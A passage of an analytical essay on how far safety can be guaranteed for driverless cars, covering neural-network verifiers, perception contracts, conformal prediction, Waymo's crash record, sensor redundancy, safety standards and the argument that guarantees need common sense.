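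Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the latest annual competition for verifiers, three programs answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

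### What verifiers can handle now

The winner of the 2026 competition was α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at American universities. It had the following results on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Weights per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
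| Small photographs (a residual network) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is within a factor of four of the size of Waymo's 500-million-weight network, and the verifier proved every property it was given. But some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16 and were much harder to verify, although the benchmark's designers, the team behind α,β-CROWN, had removed the easy cases. Transformers, which most vision-language models use, contain more complicated functions than ReLU.

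The traffic-sign test is the closest to a driving task. It used nine photographs of German signs, three for each of three networks, and five limits on how much the pixels could change, which made 45 cases. The verifier did not prove the network's answer stable in any of them, and in 36 it found an altered image that changed the answer. Two of the three networks label more than 95% of German test signs correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary images doesn't imply that a network withstands small changes to them. These networks use only +1 and −1 as weights almost throughout, to save memory and power, and other designs may do better.

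For object detection, the competition uses a cut-down version of the YOLO detector that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The property to be proved is that after any small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with sufficient confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The property is useful, but a network could satisfy it and still report nonexistent objects elsewhere in the image.

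Another benchmark uses camera movements, which seem much more relevant to a car than arbitrary pixel changes, but the movements are tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. The verifier proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted six.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network, reported by Ladner and colleagues, correctly labelled 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range would alter the answer. For a network trained for a limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these images correctly. A developer who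 chose the provable network for a car would accept many more errors on ordinary images in return for protection against small changes, which is not a good trade for safety.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and the second-placed program, which a team at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write over two months, gave none. But the organisers may miss a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, one program reported proofs for all 200 questions, while no other reported more than 123. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers removed most images with known counterexamples. They hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

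### Perception contracts

A car can drive safely with an imperfect description of the scene. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the speed limit. A group led by Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has turned this idea into a method of proof. The group calls the bound on the error a *perception contract*.

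The limit can depend on the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. Suppose a car can stray up to 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane before a wheel crosses the line. Its true offset from the centre is d, and the perception network's estimate is d + e, where e is the error. At each step the controller steers back by half the estimated offset, while wind or a bend can push the car sideways by an amount w of up to 0.2 metres. The next offset is

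d′ = d − 0.5(d + e) + w = 0.5d − 0.5e + w

so |d′| ≤ 0.5|d| + 0.5|e| + 0.2. The right-hand side is at most 0.8 whenever

|e| ≤ 1.2 − |d|

This last inequality is the contract. It allows the network an error of up to 1.2 metres in the middle of the lane, but only 0.4 metres at the edge. If the car starts inside the lane and the network's error satisfies the contract at every step, each step that begins inside the lane also ends inside it, so the car never leaves the lane.

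A perception contract assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires two properties. *Correctness* means that the vehicle stays safe if every output comes from M(x). *Conformance* means that the real network's output lies in M(x) in every state and environment under consideration. Together they imply that the real vehicle is safe.

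Engineers can often prove correctness, because it concerns the controller and the mechanics of the vehicle, both of which they can write down. Conformance concerns the network, the camera and the weather. The perception software in the 2023 study, which guides aircraft landings and racing drones, was well beyond what verifiers could handle. The group therefore measures conformance on samples. If a fraction p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate p satisfies

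p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For example, if 99.5% of 23,000 samples conform, one can be 99% confident that the true rate is at least 98.5%. But for a camera that takes ten images a second, that rate still allows a violation about every seven seconds on average. The inequality also assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone drew the samples. The algorithm in the study fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful developer would check the result on fresh ones.

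A violation of the contract need not cause an accident. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that the physical world changes smoothly, so a vehicle can often tolerate an occasional wrong output. This is a good reason to analyse the whole vehicle instead of the network alone. But a proof that assumes the contract holds at every step no longer applies once the network breaks it, and covering occasional violations would require extending the proof.

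The 2021 study followed the same order as the example above. The researchers first used a program-analysis tool on the controller's code to find how much error a lane-keeping car could tolerate, then measured in a simulator how often a lane-detection network stayed within that limit. It did so more than 90% of the time under some conditions and much less often under others. Developers can use the low figures to find where the network needs work.

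The landing study also searched for the conditions under which a contract holds. If the algorithm can't prove the landing safe for the whole range of lighting and starting positions, it narrows the range and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The algorithm found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. The result is in effect an operational design domain derived from a proof, although the proof still depends on measured conformance.

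*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), a more recent paper from the same group, uses contracts while the vehicle is moving. The car's true state is unknown, so the method works backwards from the network's output to the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. If the network places the car in front 30 metres away, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 34 metres, the controller assumes 22. Miao and colleagues tested the method on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had led to safety violations. It prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%) and made the corrected drives only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to the estimated sets of states, which were learned from data and did not always meet the conformance requirement of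 containing the true state.

Contracts work best for quantities that always have a value, such as a car's offset from the lane centre or an aircraft's angle to the runway. On a city street, a pedestrian may or may not be present, and missing one can't be measured as an error in metres. A contract could instead require the network to report every pedestrian within 40 metres, and an engineer could prove that a car with such a network brakes in time. The difficulty would then be showing that the real network meets the requirement.

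### Conformal prediction

A contract needs a figure for how large the network's errors can be, and conformal prediction is a popular way to obtain one from recorded data. Suppose engineers run a system N times, record the error each time and sort the errors from the smallest, z₍₁₎, to the largest, z₍N₎. If they are willing to accept a failure rate of α, the bound is

q = z₍ₖ₎, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

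and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The next error will be at most q with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when engineers rank it with the 99 recorded ones. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed, but it requires the errors, including the new one, to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable.

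Successive video frames aren't exchangeable, because a network that misjudges a distance in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating each complete drive as one observation and recording its largest error. A change in the streets is harder to handle. If they record all the errors in summer, a January error is likely to rank among the largest, and the bound no longer holds.

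Even when errors are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of drives are at night, a bound that holds in 99% of daytime drives and 59% of night drives holds in 95% overall. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also requires a lot of data. For α = 0.000001, the formula gives no finite bound with fewer than 999,999 recorded runs.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combine conformal prediction with a proof about the vehicle's movement. Earlier methods set a separate error bound for each moment of a run. But errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving, since a lidar may work well in a straight corridor and badly near a corner. They therefore divide the possible states into regions and compute a bound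 for each:

1. They divide the total failure rate α among the regions, so that α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M = α.
2. For each recorded run, they find the largest error within each region.
3. They apply the quantile formula to these errors to get a bound ηᵢ for region i. The chance that a new run exceeds any of the bounds is at most the sum of the αᵢ, which is α.
4. They compute every state the vehicle could reach if its error in region i never exceeded ηᵢ. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − α.

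They tested the method on two systems, with α = 0.05. Mountain Car is a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated its position from blurred images over 90 steps. The other system was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to take a corner in 50 steps, or five seconds. For each system they recorded 4,000 runs and set half aside for testing. The table compares the results with the smallest reachable sets from each method:

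| System | Bounds set by | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | state | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | state | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Smaller reachable sets make it easier to prove that a vehicle avoids something. The new method shrank them by about a fifth for Mountain Car, but took more than five times as much computing time. For the racing car, it shrank them by only half a percent, though it slightly increased the proven distance from the walls, from at most 20.0 centimetres with the older method to 21.0. The figures just below 95% could be due to chance.

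Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a distribution shift, which is true for the network because its training images weren't blurred. But the runs used to calculate the bounds had the same blur as the test runs, so the errors remained exchangeable. The experiment shows that conformal bounds can remain valid when a network faces conditions it wasn't trained on, provided engineers have recorded its errors in those conditions. It doesn't test blur that first appears after the car is in service, which is the case that matters for the long tail.

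With a 95% guarantee for each corner, a taxi could still leave its computed limits at one corner in twenty. It wouldn't necessarily hit anything, but the proof would no longer rule out a collision. For a failure rate of one in a million per corner, divided equally among nine regions, engineers would need about nine million recorded runs for a single corner.

### The specification gap

None of these methods proves that a network recognises pedestrians, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A definition would have to include a child in a carnival costume and a pair of legs visible behind a van, and exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Anyone with such a definition could use it as the detector instead of training a network. Hsieh and colleagues call the correctness of perception models "hard if not impossible to specify".

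Verifiers avoid this problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled. The label takes the place of a definition, and the proof extends it to images so similar that the right answer can't have changed. ε has to be small because a large enough change could remove the pedestrian from the image, and "pedestrian" would no longer be the right answer.

ACAS Xu doesn't have this difficulty, because its inputs are physical quantities such as distances, angles and speeds. Its designers can require, for instance, that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers can check this for a whole range of distances and speeds, most of which nobody has tested.

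Statistical guarantees do not require a formula for correct perception, only someone who can judge, case by case, whether the network was right. People can usually do this for pedestrians, though they may disagree about whether a few scattered cones close a lane. The specification gap therefore limits formal guarantees much more than statistical ones.

One reply is that engineers should specify the vehicle's behaviour rather than the network's outputs. Hsieh and colleagues make this argument about lanes, which are hard to define in terms of pixels even though it is easy to state that a car must stay in one. In the lane example above, the requirement was that |d| never exceed 0.8 metres. Similarly, engineers can require a car never to touch another object while moving, which covers pedestrians, scooter riders and llamas without defining any of them.

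I think this reply is right about what to specify, but it doesn't remove the gap.

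## What driving records and safety cases can establish

Even if engineers can't prove that a car will never hit anyone, they can count how often it does. Over enough miles, that count gives a statistical guarantee for the whole vehicle, including its planner and brakes.

### The zero-failure bound

The earlier calculation for 3,000 pedestrians at crossings works for miles too. If a car fails with probability r in any given mile, it drives n miles without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, this probability must be at most 5%:

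e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release.

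Google's test fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, a web page that Waymo updates regularly. The total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the pace of those six months, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

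Waymo has therefore almost reached the famous figure, but the simple bound does not apply, because there have been deaths. In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper reported that Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the bound becomes 6.3 / 127 million, or about 5 deaths per 100 million miles. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the human rate as one death per 80 million miles, so the bound is about four times the human rate. The same two crashes are also compatible with a rate less than a quarter of the human one. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths.

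### Waymo's record on injuries

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a much firmer comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The human baseline comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also assume that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raise the baseline accordingly. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

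A peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. A newer analysis by the same group, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), also adjusts for the time of day. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 am, when Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving than people do. The group calculated that people driving in the same mix of places and hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

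These analysts all work for Waymo. An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Its researchers went through the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results, which also favour Waymo:

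| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes compared | Difference from human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | any injury | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | serious injury or death | −95% |
| Scanlon and colleagues, to September 2025 | 127 million | any injury | −82% (−77% to −88%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues, to September 2025 | 127 million | serious injury or death | −90% (−78% to −100%) |
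| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | about 50 million | police-reportable | −68% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | about 50 million | any injury | −81% |

The IIHS figures vary a good deal between cities. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, compared with 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to report it.

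### What the critics say

Zipper interviewed several researchers who were unconvinced by the company's figures. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless safety. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses that complaint. Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. This is a good reason not to compare their record with the national death rate, but it matters less for the injury figures, whose baseline excludes freeways.

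Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody inside. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so some of the reduction in injuries occurs because the cars are empty, not because they drive better. But airbags deploy even in empty cars, and Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. An empty car can still injure pedestrians, and Waymo has 93% fewer crashes in which they are hurt.

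Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that Waymo's remote staff help its cars out of difficulties, and that outsiders don't know how much. The crash figures are still accurate, but they measure the safety of the cars and staff together. If Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring more staff, its past record would be weaker evidence of the larger fleet's safety.

One 2026 report reached the opposite conclusion about severe crashes. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans calculated that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) found that one crash made up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when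 a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the queue and pushed another car into the Waymo. If the rate does rest on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 4.4, a range too wide to show that Waymo is more dangerous. The same small count is also a reason for caution about the second digit of Waymo's 95%.

### What an average can hide

A car can have a low average crash rate and still perform very badly in a rare situation. Suppose a car met a certain kind of junction once in ten million miles and injured someone there every second time. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72, still less than a fifth of the human rate, although no one would license a driver who injured someone at half of such junctions. The fleet would have met this kind of junction only about 27 times in its history.

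Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that officials in Austin said Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, it doesn't cover the closed lanes and work zones that led to several of the 2026 recalls and California's freeway order.

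Another problem is that many cars can fail at once. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software and react to the same event in the same way. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. The zero-failure bound assumes that miles are independent, which is not true when one event affects a whole city. A thousand cars that drive for a year without an earthquake provide a thousand car-years of evidence about ordinary traffic but none about earthquakes. When an earthquake happens, the thousand cars will provide something closer to one observation than a thousand.

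### New software and new cities

The bound also assumes that r stays the same, but Waymo changes its software often and combines the miles of all versions in its statistics. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight.

If the mileage count restarted with each major update, the time needed to show that a new version is safer than human drivers would depend on the kind of harm. Waymo's fleet now drives nearly four million miles a week. At its usual rate, it has two or three injury crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have about 15. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's rate is about 2 per million miles, well below the human rate of 3.77. A week at the usual rate is therefore enough to show that a new version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. For deaths,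 it would take at least 16 months without a major update, and longer if anyone died.

Discarding the old record completely is probably too strict, because a new version usually shares most of its design with the last one. But a small change can have a large effect. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Even a week's evidence comes only after the new version is on the street, so developers need some other reason to trust it on the first day.

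A new city raises a similar difficulty. Waymo (2026) cites Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. Over 8.6 million miles there, the cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, in line with the other cities. This is good evidence that the system doesn't depend on the streets of Phoenix. But each city counts as only one observation of whether the record carries over to new cities. Even if Waymo's five cities were a random sample and all had good results, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad result in a sixth would be 45%, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Engineers know more than this calculation assumes, because they can compare roads and traffic before they launch, and they also know that none of the five cities gets appreciable snow.

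### Redundancy and correlated errors

If a low failure rate takes too long to measure directly, developers can try to calculate it from the failure rates of components that are easier to test. Suppose a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A developer could then support that figure by testing each detector on about 3,700 pedestrians, whereas testing the pair directly would take three million.

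When errors are correlated, the probability that both detectors miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each detector and ρ the correlation between their errors. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A correlation that most people would call weak has made the pair a hundred times worse. The reason is easier to see from the second detector's point of failure: once the first has missed a pedestrian, the chance that the second misses too is about 10%, instead of 0.1%.

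Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, used this formula to examine whether redundancy could make testing affordable. They estimated that testing perception directly, for a system at least ten times safer than a human driver, would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than €1 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Using two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million images. But if the systems' errors had a correlation of only 0.01, redundancy could reduce the number of images by no more than a factor of 100.

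They then measured how strongly the errors of small networks were correlated on simple tasks. For two networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58, while changing the design of one network made hardly any difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was about 0.73 with the same training images and 0.65 with separate ones. Some images are hard, and networks tend to fail on the same ones.

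Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation by penalising two networks during training for making the same mistake. A mild penalty helped a little. A severe one brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving the networks different views of the object worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Individual networks were right 70% to 82% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 97% of the time.

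These were toy problems with error rates far above those of a driving system, so the correlations don't carry over to a real car. Cameras, lidar and radar differ more than two views of a digit do, and darkness that blinds a camera doesn't affect lidar. But a van can hide a child from all three. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that different sensors back each other up well in detecting an obstacle, but less well in classifying it. Lidar can confirm that something is on the road, but may not help much in deciding whether it is a plastic bag.

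A developer could measure the correlation on real sensors, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as many examples as testing the pair directly. For the pair to reach one in a million, ρ has to be about 0.001 or less. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only as 1/√n, so confirming such a small value takes around three million examples. Redundancy still makes a car safer, but it doesn't much reduce the testing needed to show how much safer.

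### What a safety case has to show

No single kind of evidence is sufficient, so developers combine several in a safety case. Three documents describe much of what a driverless car's safety case should contain.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera failing to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a short circuit. Under ISO 21448, developers have to look for weaknesses like the camera's and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk, and test the result. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must show that the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and must search for unknown ones, using methods such as driving and simulation,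 until there is good reason to think that few are left.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to the learned parts of a vehicle. It calls for safety requirements on the network itself, data that match those requirements, and an argument that the trained network meets them. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as principal author, covers the safety case as a whole. It requires explicit claims supported by arguments and evidence, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology or a number of test miles.

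The three documents cover different parts of the low-sun problem. Under ISO 21448, engineers identify the glare as a trigger, add lidar, and slow the car when it drives into the sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they show that the training and test data contain enough pedestrians in such light, and that the network misses no more than a stated share of them. Under UL 4600, they argue that camera and lidar rarely fail together, then count how often, in service, the lidar detects a pedestrian the camera missed. If that happens more often than they assumed, they have to revise the safety case.

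The standard of success is the absence of unreasonable risk, as in the new UN rules. No test can settle which risks are unreasonable, because that is partly a moral and political judgement. Waymo uses the same standard. Its safety case has to support the decision to release a version, and Waymo later uses crash statistics to check whether that decision was right. A favourable average would not be enough by itself, since a car could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still pose an unreasonable risk to schoolchildren getting off a bus.

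A safety case is only as sound as its assumptions, and the company that wants to release the car makes most of them. Waymo says it evaluates every new version against its acceptance criteria, so it presumably did this for the versions it later recalled.

### How far a guarantee can go without understanding

These calculations don't depend on whether the car understands traffic. The zero-failure bound would be the same for a human driver, a set of hand-written rules or a neural network. Waymo's record already supports a guarantee of this kind for injury crashes on surface streets in its five cities. About 183 such crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of roughly 0.8 per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate. The guarantee holds provided that the streets and the software stay much as they were.

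Developers can protect such a guarantee by keeping cars to conditions in which they already have a driving record. For example, they can keep cars out of snow, open new cities slowly, and release each version to a few cars first. These limits shrink the operational design domain, and they can't exclude every unfamiliar condition. Power cuts can happen without warning, and a police officer may step into any junction. The record for those situations is thin, so the safety case needs another reason to expect the car to cope. General knowledge of how people and objects behave would be one such reason, if developers could show that the car had it.

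## The argument that guarantees need common sense, and the replies

Several well-known researchers think that general knowledge is more than a useful addition to a safety case. In their view, nobody can guarantee the safety of a car in open city traffic unless the car has common sense. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. A guarantee has to cover every situation in the operational design domain.
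2. Nobody can list the situations of a city in advance.
3. A car can find the right response to an unlisted situation only by inferring it from general knowledge of objects, people and social rules.

If all of this is true, a guarantee needs common sense, though common sense alone might not be enough for one.

### Who makes the argument

The most thorough version of this argument is in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021). David Harel and Joseph Sifakis are known for rigorous methods of building software. Harel invented a widely used notation for describing how complex systems react to events, and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, which searches every state a system can reach for a violation of its specification. The three argue that engineers must be able to assure regulators that a system will behave correctly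 even in dangerous situations "never even thought about previously". They list things that people handle routinely but cars did not yet handle adequately, such as the whims of cyclists, an officer's spoken instructions, badly marked diversions, a passenger who falls ill and people who abuse the car. They doubt that anyone can prescribe in advance what a system should do in each case.

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, conclude that the task goes "well beyond the limits of weak AI", meaning AI built for particular tasks. A neural network works from pixels to labels, whereas people also use what they know about the world to work out what they are probably looking at. A driver who sees a stop sign half covered in snow checks the visible part against the size, colour and usual place of stop signs, while a network has to learn to recognise snowy signs from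 examples.

Their other example is an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They say a person could never make this mistake, because people know that traffic lights can't be in the sky. The example is weaker than it looks, because many traffic lights do appear against the sky from the driver's seat, and a car can rule out the moon with geometry. On a flat, straight road, a light 5 metres above the camera appears about 3° above the horizontal from 100 metres away and 14° from 20 metres, while the moon stays at the same angle.

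Sifakis and Harel cite a 2015 survey of common sense in AI by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis contrasted closed worlds such as board games, where the rules never change, with the open-ended world of the street, where they argued people can't trust AI until it has common sense. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that success at a narrow task is not a first step towards general intelligence, and that common sense has always been the obstacle between the two.

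The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew on his own neighbourhood to make the case in *Edge Cases for Self Driving Cars* (2017). On the narrow streets of Cambridge, Massachusetts, a blocked road can force drivers to go the wrong way up a one-way street, so a car that never breaks a rule would get stuck. Missy Cummings, who had advised the US road safety regulator, wrote in 2023 that the AI in cars, like that in chatbots, guesses from patterns and can't grasp context as a person would. Marcus and Brooks also had a commercial interest for a time, because in 2019 they helped to found Robust.AI, a company that set out to give robots common sense.

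Latapie makes the strongest form of the argument in *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025), claiming that driving without human help on every road and in all weather is unattainable without common sense. Latapie expects current methods to level off before reaching that goal. But Latapie defines common sense as an ability, shared by all animals, to adapt to new surroundings with very little prior knowledge. An animal can have that ability without knowing that a police officer's signal overrides a green light. Sifakis and Harel want nearly the opposite, a machine with "an extremely rich body of symbolic knowledge", which is closer to what city traffic demands.

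### Covering every situation

The first premise is true of formal guarantees by definition, but a statistical guarantee bounds only the total harm from all situations, listed or not. Suppose a car meets an unlisted situation once every 1,000 miles and injures someone in one in 10,000 of those situations. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, which a city could reasonably accept given that human drivers have 3.77 in total.

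The premise is therefore too strong, but the argument can use a weaker one, that a guarantee has to bound the harm from unlisted situations. The argument keeps much of its force because someone still has to justify the figure of one in 10,000, and a crash record offers little evidence about situations too rare to appear in it.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls the idea that AI is "good enough" for some uses a dangerous lure, and wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours. Human drivers have about one death per 80 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death about every 3.2 million hours, a rate roughly 30 times his limit even if only deaths count as failures. Showing by driving alone that a fleet meets the limit would take 300 million hours without a failure, which is 7.5 billion miles, or about 36 years at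 the four million miles a week that Waymo's fleet now drives. One can ask more of a machine that repeats the same mistake in thousands of cars, but society does not decide who may drive by a standard that would disqualify every human driver.

Human drivers have common sense but come with no guarantee either, yet Sifakis has a good reason for trusting them more than machines. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and then lets her drive for 50 years. This makes sense only because the examiner assumes that any human being has a mental model of the world, a grasp of the rules, an awareness of what other drivers intend and some capacity for ethical judgement when something unforeseen happens. A machine that passes the same test has shown only that it can behave correctly under those conditions.

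This argument is convincing about the driving test but less so about Waymo's 271 million miles, which would take more than 400 people a lifetime to drive. That much evidence is enough to predict how the car will do in ordinary traffic without assuming anything about its mental life. Such assumptions matter in rare cases, where there is little evidence about the car and where people rely on one another's good sense.

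### Why passing a hard test may prove little

Engineers usually test a car on the hardest version of a situation and assume that, if it passes, it can handle the easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a car *rational* if this assumption is true of it. Suppose another car cuts in, and the test varies the gap and the speeds of both cars. With 20 values for each of these three variables, there are 8,000 combinations. A rational car that passes the hardest combination will also pass the other 7,999, but if the car isn't rational, engineers learn only about the combination they tested.

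A second property, *determinacy*, concerns where a test starts. If a car completes an overtaking manoeuvre, it should also complete it when the test starts halfway through. Most of the eight open autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not satisfy these properties. An autopilot might cope with a crowded junction but fail at the same junction with fewer cars. Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible at present.

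Sifakis blames the inconsistency partly on the lack of robust common-sense reasoning. But a car can be consistent in this way without understanding anything. A controller that follows the braking formula given earlier brakes less hard the further away an obstacle is, so if it passes one stopping test, it can't fail an easier version. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots for rationality and determinacy, which is an ordinary engineering remedy. Their results also come from open autopilots, and Waymo's software may do better or worse.

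### Three kinds of configuration instead of endless scenes

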